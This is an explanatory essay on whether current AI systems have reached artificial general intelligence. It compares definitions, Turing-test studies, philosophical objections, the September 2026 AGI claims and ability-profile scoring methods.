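# Are current AI systems close to artificial general intelligence? The arguments, the tests of reasoning, and what a system's account of itself can show

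## What general intelligence means and which systems are in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly the whole range of cognitive tasks, from arithmetic and writing to planning and learning a new job. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them specified a definition or a test.

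The term "artificial general intelligence" predates current AI systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), traces it to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud and then to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It caught on among people who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, had beaten the world chess champion but could do nothing except play chess. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that "AGI" was an attempt to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. The definition in Goertzel's book also required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", which most later definitions dropped.

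### Models and agents

A large language model (a "model" for short) is a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers used to turn a passage of text into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers train it in two stages. First they feed it an enormous body of text, and at each point a training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the piece that really came next a little more probable. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that predicting text is special because doing it well takes a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.

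The first stage produces a network that can continue documents but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, developers train it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as programming exercises. After that, the numbers set by training ordinarily stay fixed, so anything the network "learns" during use is held only in the text it is given, which includes the conversation so far and any notes the surrounding software supplies.

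A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. If the model's output contains a command, such as to search the web or edit a file, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the job is done. In a test, the software around the model is called the harness. It determines what information the model receives, what is kept from earlier steps, and which tools the model can use.

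That makes it unclear what one is testing. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and testing the bare model would not show how the product performs. They admit that this awkwardly makes the intelligence one ascribes to a model depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

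The leading AI systems in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, going by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which placed Gemini third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Much of the published evidence concerns their predecessors, especially GPT-4 (2023), GPT-5 (2025) and GPT-6 Astra, which featured in the September announcements.

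### Five definitions

Legg came back to the problem with Marcus Hutter a few years after coining the term. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the definitions that psychologists had offered and extracted a common core: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". ("Agent" here means anything that acts, a person or a thermostat included.) They then turned the sentence into a formula:

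$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess is one; so is a coin-guessing game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
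- V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

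The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In Legg and Hutter's examples, Deep Blue earns a very high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue fails in nearly every other environment. It therefore scores below a trivial program that records which action earned a reward after which observation. That program scores below one that looks two steps back. For example, a program with no record of its last move cannot learn to alternate between "up" and "down" in an environment that rewards alternating.

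Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and offer Υ as a definition for tests to approximate. The weighting is more contentious, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. Legg and Hutter also do not know how high a human would score, since much of the brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses. Without a human score, Υ cannot show whether machines have caught up with people.

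In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argues that intelligence can only be measured over a definite range of tasks, and he deliberately uses the human range because it is the only one we know how to assess. Within that range, he measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than the skills themselves. If two systems begin with the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks neither could have known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Chollet doesn't count skill alone because a developer with unlimited training data or unlimited hand-coded knowledge can reach any level of performance on a given task, without showing how the system would do on another. He thinks a fair test would assume only the knowledge humans seem to be born with, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and basic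 geometry. His ARC puzzles are an attempt at such a test.

In his formal version, a finished program that plays one game is a product of intelligence, and the intelligent system is the procedure that generated it. On that reading, a language model with fixed weights looks more like the product, except to the extent that it picks up new tasks from the text it is given.

OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI by economic performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition would require comparing machines with humans across occupations, but the charter does not specify which occupations to include or how much supervision, time or money the machine may use. It is also doubtful that economic value is a sign of general intelligence, since a machine can take over a job merely by being cheap. OpenAI now relies on the term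 less, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and explicitly leaves out economic criteria. The paper proposes testing AI roughly as psychologists test people, by measuring ten separate abilities that carry equal weight. A system with a full score on all ten would be AGI.

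The loosest definition of artificial general intelligence is a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, started from it in a *Nature* comment of February 2026. Several readers quote it, mostly to attack it, in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. Applying the definition means gathering evidence of breadth across subjects and depth within them. It includes no list of tasks and no pass mark, and the four academics consider any exact threshold arbitrary.

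### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system that proves research-level theorems, does most other desk work about as well as a good graduate, and starts every session with no memory of the previous one.

It probably passes by the *Nature* definition, since most cognitive tasks fit into one sitting and "almost all" leaves room for those that do not. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, likens the missing recall of present models to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder in people, and does not think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. Still, the result depends on whether one counts following a project for a year as a single task among thousands or as a large part of what adults use their minds for.

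The system does not meet Hendrycks and colleagues' standard for general intelligence, even though it can prove theorems. They give equal weight to ten abilities, one of which is storing new long-term memories, so a system that cannot do this can score at most 90%. Mathematics is another of the ten, so even the deepest proofs can add no more than 10 percentage points.

The theorems would not persuade Chollet either, because they show skill but not how much practice it took. The forgetting might do little harm in a short test, since the system could learn and perform within one session. Over a year it would be ruinous, because the system would have to go through the same experience again every morning. Efficiency comes in degrees, so there is no threshold to pass. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) draws that conclusion from Chollet's definition and treats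 general intelligence as a scale. Υ is also a scale. Our system would rank far above Deep Blue but below an otherwise identical system with a memory, which could exploit patterns that run across sessions.

OpenAI's wording gives the least settled answer. An accountant who forgot every client overnight would not keep the job. But an employer could give an AI system software that saves notes at the end of each session and supplies them at the start of the next. If that software counts as part of the system, as the advice of Burnell and colleagues on built-in tools suggests, then the system may be able to do the work, and the question becomes how well notes can substitute for learning.

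The definitions disagree about real systems in much the same way. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only if AGI means good performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under the definitions of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, and there was too little evidence about jobs to judge it under the economic definition. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and newer systems have since overtaken the ones assessed, so the individual verdicts are of little use today. But the definitions may well keep giving different verdicts on newer systems, because they measure different things.

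### Two senses of "close"

"Close to AGI" can mean that little ability is missing or that little time is left, and either can be true without the other. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, that wide gap had mostly closed: GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Memory did not show the same progress. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. If one such ability were all that was missing, closing the gap could still take anywhere from a few months to decades, depending on whether anyone has the right idea.

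It is hard to measure how far a system is from general intelligence, because an average score hides its weakest faculty. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, among them memory and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking and control over it), and expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one will be unable to do some ordinary human tasks. A system that is nine-tenths of the way to general intelligence on average may therefore be unable to do half the jobs in an office.

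Forecast dates also depend on wording. Aguilera Briones cites surveys of experts whose median forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers is 2047. For the full automation of labour, the respondents did not reach even odds until 2116. They answered before any of today's leading systems existed, so the dates are weak evidence about current systems. But the gap of about seventy years between two such similar questions is a reason to check exactly what any forecast is predicting.

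### Superintelligence and consciousness

Agüera y Arcas complains, in Musser's article, that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they want to know whether a machine is conscious. Superintelligence is ability beyond the human level across virtually all tasks, whereas generality concerns only the range of tasks a system can handle. A system can be superhuman without being general, as a pocket calculator is. It can also be general without being very capable, as Agüera y Arcas says the first, barely articulate large language models were. An AI that settles a famous conjecture has therefore shown great ability in one area, which does not by itself show that it is general. AGI does not require perfection either, Chen argues in an article by Johnson, a writer at his university, since no individual human knows everything or solves every problem.

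Consciousness, which means having experiences such as feeling pain, is separate from general intelligence. The five definitions all concern what a system can do or learn to do, and none mentions experience. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* reserves the older phrase "strong AI" for a machine with consciousness or a true mind. A mouse presumably has experiences but cannot do algebra, and a machine might do algebra without having experiences. Some theories of consciousness tie it to particular cognitive abilities, but a high score on a test of those abilities would be evidence of experience only to someone who already accepted the theory.

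### Setting tasks and asking the system

There are two ways to probe a system. One can set it tasks and score the results, or one can ask it about itself.

In the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine has to pass as human in typed conversation. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recounts that Turing liked questions and answers because they could bring in almost any field of human activity. The judge may ask for a sonnet or a sum. The game tests how well the machine replies, although it looks like a test of what the machine says about itself, and the judge doesn't have to believe the machine if it says "I am human".

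If we ask a system what it is, we are treating its reply as testimony, so it matters whether the reply is true. Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk*, written by a chief executive who also does research on AGI, describes questioning several models about their inner lives. Most said they had none, and others gradually withdrew their claims under cross-examination. Only Anthropic's Claude maintained its claim, which the author attributed to the "constitution" that Anthropic later published for it. If that is right, the answer reflected Anthropic's choices and would have been the same whether or not Claude had an inner life.

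Some self-reports are easier to check. For example, a model can predict whether it will get the next problem right and then try it. This kind of self-knowledge is an ability like any other, which is why Burnell and colleagues include metacognition among their ten faculties, although they find few good tests of it so far.

### Four positions

Chen and his co-authors hold that today's models already have general intelligence, because they show the flexible competence that leads us to call individual people generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues think the models have made great progress but still lack particular abilities, especially long-term memory. Others say the systems are not close because something basic is wrong with how they learn. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks a truly intelligent machine would not need to train on the whole internet first. Some doubt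 that the question has a definite answer. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, holds that the term properly describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities a system has. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question more than Chen's answer to it.

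## The case that general intelligence has already been reached

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks start from how people judge one another. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to find out whether she understands her work. We talk to her, see what problems she can solve, and call her intelligent on the strength of that. The four academics want the same treatment for machines. Going by Johnson's account and the passages that Daily Nous reproduces, their argument has six steps:

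1. Individual people have general intelligence. (Chen and his co-authors assume this and set aside the view that nobody has it.)
2. We credit people with it because of how they behave, converse and solve problems. No single test settles the matter, but evidence adds up.
3. Machines should face the same standard, so they need not be perfect or superhuman, and they don't have to work the way a brain does.
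4. The evidence falls into three tiers. The Turing-test tier takes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier takes gold-medal performance at an olympiad, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier takes revolutionary scientific discoveries. By February 2026, models had reached the Turing-test and expert tiers.
5. General intelligence is the best explanation for so much competence in so many fields.
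6. Current models therefore have general intelligence, insofar as individual people do.

The missing top tier does little to weaken the case, because almost no one has made a revolutionary discovery. The comparison with humans favours the models, since we credit most people with general intelligence after a few minutes' conversation, even though they have never won a medal for mathematics. A critic therefore has to name an ability that general intelligence requires and models lack, or explain why the same behaviour should count for less when a machine produces it. Some philosophers already accept the case. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), thinks the answer has been yes for more than two years.

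### The Turing test

The best-known evidence for the lowest tier is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). (This is Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the same university as Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment.) An interrogator exchanged typed messages on a split screen with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human, and after five minutes had to choose between them. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as interrogator and witness, and analysed 1,023 games. Random guessing would give the machine a win rate of 50%.

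Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some background such as recent news. Others were also told to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a control, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. If interrogators couldn't tell that ELIZA was a machine, their failure to identify a modern model wouldn't be evidence of that model's ability.

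| Machine witness | Win rate, students | Win rate, online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, so they were not just guessing, but in 73% of games they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over the real person. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games and ELIZA in 17%.

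One objection is that the result may owe much to the persona the researchers wrote for the models. Jones and Bergen answer that every machine runs on somebody's instructions. Bergen also concedes, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models may be better at appearing human than at figuring out what that would take. A newer model seems able to do both. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role prompt, added only a rule about the length of its answers, and ran the test in Finnish, where they expected it to fail. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is small, but this finding makes it hard to attribute the earlier result to the researchers' persona.

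Turing's criterion was whether interrogators would misjudge a machine as often as they misjudge a man pretending to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that his often-quoted figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from a pass mark for the test.

Winning also probably doesn't take much intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, though it is vastly more capable at almost everything else, so the test can't have ranked the two by intelligence. Jones and Bergen suggest that it measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human.

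A machine can fool a judge without writing like a person. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people pairs of written answers to short stories about things like irony and deception, one by a human and one by GPT-5. People told them apart only somewhat better than chance, while a simple statistical model that used features such as typos and punctuation was right 92.5% of the time.

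The 73% figure therefore supports little more than "adequate conversation". The philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, dismisses all of Chen's evidence as a stale appeal to the Turing test. That is unfair to the expert-tier evidence, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who the judge thinks wrote it.

### Bodies, goals, errors and slow learning

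Chen and his co-authors regard the demand for a body as a prejudice that people apply only to AI. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if it only spoke to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story replies at Daily Nous that their own definition measures machines against what humans can do, so they can hardly call it human-centred bias to include human tasks that involve movement. Will Conner adds that Hawking did have a body. He thinks the serious form of the objection is about feedback, because a general intelligence has to respond to its surroundings and adapt.

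Story identifies a real awkwardness in the definition, although the words "almost all" and "cognitive" leave some room to answer the objection. Conner's point applies more strongly to a model on its own than to an agent. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries again, so it gets some feedback, though of a much narrower kind than an infant gets from a kitchen floor.

The four academics concede that models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked, and say that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't required for intelligence. Conner finds this argument far too brief. He thinks it is plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when it meets a new situation, and that the comparison to the oracle doesn't rebut this.

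An unsigned commenter at Leiter Reports explains why one might think general intelligence requires having goals of one's own. When nobody has specified the task, somebody has to decide what is worth doing. If that is always the user, then the general intelligence belongs to the user and the model is a very versatile tool. On this view, the oracle is a poor counterexample, since the Greeks presumed that a god with purposes stood behind it. Another commenter replies that models already set themselves subgoals, and that companies keep them from developing their own goals because it would be dangerous. Researchers have experimented with agents that invent their own goals. If the second commenter is right, models lack goals partly because companies chose to make them that way. But a subgoal serves a goal that someone else has supplied, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

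Models also "hallucinate", meaning they confidently state falsehoods. Chen and his co-authors answer that this is becoming rarer and that humans, too, confidently assert false memories. Elisa Freschi thinks that using the same word for both hides a difference, because a model picks the wrong statistical association and so can make mistakes quite unlike a person's. This difference is compatible with Chen's view, which allows for alien kinds of intelligence. Another comment at Daily Nous raises a more serious problem for him. The commenter would expect a philosophy professor, who can say roughly where her knowledge ends, to make her errors near that point, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. An expert who couldn't tell knowledge from guesswork would be much less of an expert. Researchers can measure whether models can tell the two apart.

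The last of these objections is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need enormous amounts of text. The *Nature* comment answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. Freschi replies that the gap between an infant and a model is too large to be just a difference in speed. She thinks it more likely that the infant recognises a pattern while the model relies on the sheer quantity of text. David Duffy agrees about the gap but doubts that it makes the two kinds of learning impossible to compare.

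The chess example works only if intelligence means level of skill. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently someone acquires skill, so by his measure the master who learned faster is more intelligent, even though both play equally well. If both took up Go, most people would expect the faster learner to do better. A commenter at Leiter Reports extends the complaint to energy and memory, and says that comparing AI with people is like firing a projectile from a giant cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that one has achieved flight.

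### Maudlin's look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that even faultless behaviour wouldn't be enough for intelligence. Consider a program with a table that pairs every possible typed conversation with a sensible next reply. The program finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the reply. It could handle any task that runs through a keyboard, such as writing a sonnet, adding numbers or finding a chess move. Yet it only matches strings of characters, and all the intelligence was in the people who filled in the table. If that is right, intelligence doesn't consist in producing good output, and good output doesn't guarantee intelligence.

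Nobody could build the table, because it would need too many entries. Jones and Bergen limited each message to 300 characters. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, that allows roughly 10<sup>443</sup> different full-length opening messages, while the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin considers this irrelevant, because the table still establishes that an unintelligent system could in principle produce the behaviour. How big such a system has to be is then an open question, and he says language models have shown that it can be much smaller than the universe.

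The table can do without intelligence because it stores every answer in advance, but a model has nowhere near enough room for that and has to work out most of its answers from something more compact. Maudlin and Chen disagree about whether working out answers this way amounts to intelligence, so Maudlin can't cite the models as examples of unintelligent systems without assuming the conclusion he is arguing for.

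Maudlin's second argument is about evidence and does not depend on the table. We understand intelligence from our own case, and we attribute it to others when we have good reason to think that they produce their answers in a broadly similar way. In his analogy, a quick look in an ordinary grocery store is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. It would not be enough if you learned that many people had spent a long time making things that look like apples, and that some might be on the shelf. Similarly, a person's good answer is stronger evidence of intelligence if they had no phone to consult.

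Behaviour is evidence of intelligence to the extent that an intelligent source is more likely to produce it than an unintelligent one. We know of hardly any way for an unaided person to answer hard questions on a dozen subjects without intelligence. A machine trained on a vast stock of human answers might do it by imitation, so its answers are weaker evidence of intelligence. Maudlin doesn't think this distinction is a prejudice in favour of flesh. He would credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence more readily than such a machine, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

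This seriously weakens the demand for equal treatment. We can apply the same rules of evidence to people and machines and still reach different verdicts, because we know different things about their origins. But knowing how a system was made only reduces the weight of its good answers. Imitation is a likely explanation for success on familiar questions, but a much less likely one for success on problems unlike anything in the training text, so enough successes on such problems could make up for this. When another commenter asks Maudlin whether any performance could persuade him by itself, he says no and cites the table, but his argument about evidence doesn't justify ruling that out.

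### Whether the mechanism leaves anything to explain

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that claims like Chen's confuse benchmark scores with flexibility, and its authors also wrote a short reply to the comment, which *Nature* printed. In another letter to the journal, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen's group treats minds and machines alike as black boxes to judge by their outputs, when only the mind is one. We don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, and we got the concept of intelligence from human beings. Engineers designed language models and know the principle on which they run, the statistical prediction of the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this principle already explains what the models do, so the explanation doesn't need to include intelligence.

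This claim is stronger than Maudlin's argument about evidence, but less convincing. An explanation at one level doesn't rule out an explanation at another. A complete account of a woman's neurons would explain every word she speaks, but it wouldn't show that she lacks intelligence. Saying that a network predicts the next word also doesn't explain how it gets from a geometry problem to a proof. Leon Bergen says in Johnson's article that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci allows that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but only in a system whose known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour. It is hard to see how any computer program could meet that condition.

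Feser denies that the dispute is about the best explanation. He compares AI to the stage magicians Penn and Teller, whose tricks we know aren't real magic, however good they are, because we know they use sleight of hand. He says computers respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so more data can only make the simulation more convincing. At Daily Nous, Ali Hasan raises a related argument, John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. Chen and his co-authors write that having a model of the world requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances differed. Hasan points out that the man in the room is a problem for this claim, and that they don't address it.

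Feser's comparison works for magic because everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't real magic. He defines real intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. But calling a trained network's behavior "mimicry" doesn't settle whether it does any of these things. Some of his readers ask whether there is anything a mere simulation could never do. If there isn't, they suggest, the difference may matter to few people besides philosophers.

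### The September announcements

Seven months after the *Nature* comment, OpenAI executive Greg Brockman reached the same conclusion without using its argument, saying at a press briefing on 3 September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, he expected people to look back in a couple of years and date AGI's creation to about this time, and thought "it might be about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

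It is unclear which definition Brockman had in mind. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributes the charter's definition to him but words it as "systems generally smarter than humans". The charter instead sets an economic test, and a system could be smarter than its users yet unable to hold down most of their jobs.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dropped his earlier hedging on 6 September and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." He congratulated OpenAI and said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way. Roytburg (2026) recalls in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that in March Huang gave the podcaster Lex Fridman a test for AGI, the ability to create a $1 billion company. His September post didn't mention that test. Gil Luria, an analyst Roytburg interviewed, thinks Astra could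 theoretically build such a company, but calls this hypothetical until someone does it alone with a model or an agent does it unaided. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test in OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% in the standard one, but ARC Prize said the result didn't prove AGI.

Both men's companies gain if people believe them. OpenAI was about to open Astra to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers. Nvidia sells the chips, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion in shares of its customers, according to The Next Web. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He did, and although that doesn't make the declaration false, his word is a poor substitute for a definition and a test. Nvidia's shares fell by 2% on the first trading day after the post.

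## The case that today's systems are close but lack particular abilities

One can accept nearly all the evidence that Chen and his co-authors present and still reject their conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues treat general intelligence as a set of separate abilities and require a system to have all of them. On this view, today's systems fall short, but AGI looks fairly near because they already have most of the abilities and researchers can name the missing ones.

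### The ten-ability score

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of more than a century of intelligence testing. Psychologists gave people many tests and worked out which scores rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis. The theory has three levels. The lowest has dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which name goes with which face. These combine into broad abilities, such as memory and visual processing. General intelligence is at the top, because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Since about 2000, nearly all the main intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals have drawn on this theory.

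Someone who is excellent at mathematics and reading almost never lacks long-term memory altogether, so a psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a few tests. A model can have strengths and gaps that rarely occur together in people, so researchers have to test each ability separately.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities and listed tasks for each. Anyone can try the tasks on a model and grade the answers by hand, using the best datasets available at the time. A high score on a dataset isn't enough on its own, and they advise rewording questions in case a developer has trained the model on them.

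Many of the tasks come from tests for people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and hears only "right" or "wrong" after each card. The person has to work out the rule, which later changes without warning. In the dual n-back test, a person follows a stream of sounds and a stream of images and reports when either one repeats an item from a few steps earlier. To test memory storage, the examiner tells the model something and asks about it later, perhaps the next day.

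Each ability is worth 10 points, so the total is a percentage.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half the marks for culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction (finding the rule behind examples); all of adaptation (the card-sorting task) |
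| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All tasks with sound, most with images and video, half of those that combine them |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | All the marks for not making up facts; a third of those for fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Half of perception, a third of image generation, all visual reasoning and scanning |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgement, part of voice quality |
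| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of ten tests, including reaction time and using a mouse |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

GPT-5 lost 43 points in all. By my count of the table's entries, it lost 23 on tasks involving images, sound or speed, 16 on long-term memory, and only 4 on reasoning or general knowledge.

 GPT-5 comes out as a system that reads and calculates very well, sees and hears rather poorly, and stores nothing new.

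Hendrycks and colleagues consider memory storage perhaps the biggest obstacle, because a model without it has to learn the context again in every conversation. They warn that developers hide this gap with workarounds. One is a very long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which lets a programmer include a whole codebase with a question. This takes a lot of computing power, and they doubt it can work for jobs that build up days or weeks of context. Another is a search tool, which helps a model avoid making up facts but doesn't let it remember its own experiences. They suggest adding a small module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

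The paper acknowledges that its equal weights are a choice, and they produce odd results at the level of individual tasks. Planning a trip around several constraints is worth one point, the same as drawing circles with a mouse. A score of 100% is also a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. It represents someone who has mastered every area on the list, from calculus to rhythm, and many graduates would score lower.

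In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer systems have no official score. The table does give some idea of what could have changed. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics, so further progress there cannot raise the total. Newer models are much better at discovering unstated rules, where GPT-5 did badly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. But full marks for reasoning would add only three points to GPT-5's total. Closing the rest of the gap would mostly require better memory, vision, hearing and speed.

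Without an official score, people have argued about Astra using other standards. Gary Marcus co-wrote the 2025 ten-ability definition, but after Huang's announcement he turned to ten requirements from a bet he had made. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts, arguing that several of the requirements look more like superintelligence. The complaint is fair if the question is whether Astra meets the 2025 definition, but it doesn't show that Astra would meet it.

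### What an average hides

A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90%, yet it would have a kind of amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called the generalised mean:

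$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here n is the number of abilities, s<sub>i</sub> is the score for ability i, and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary (arithmetic) average, so ten extra points count the same in any ability. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

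Take nine abilities at 100% and one at 0%. The arithmetic mean is 900 ÷ 10 = 90%. The geometric mean is 0%, because multiplying anything by zero gives zero. Small changes in the tenth ability then make a huge difference:

| Score for the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

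The same thing happens with real scores. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Given the scores in the table of abilities, that would raise the arithmetic mean from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

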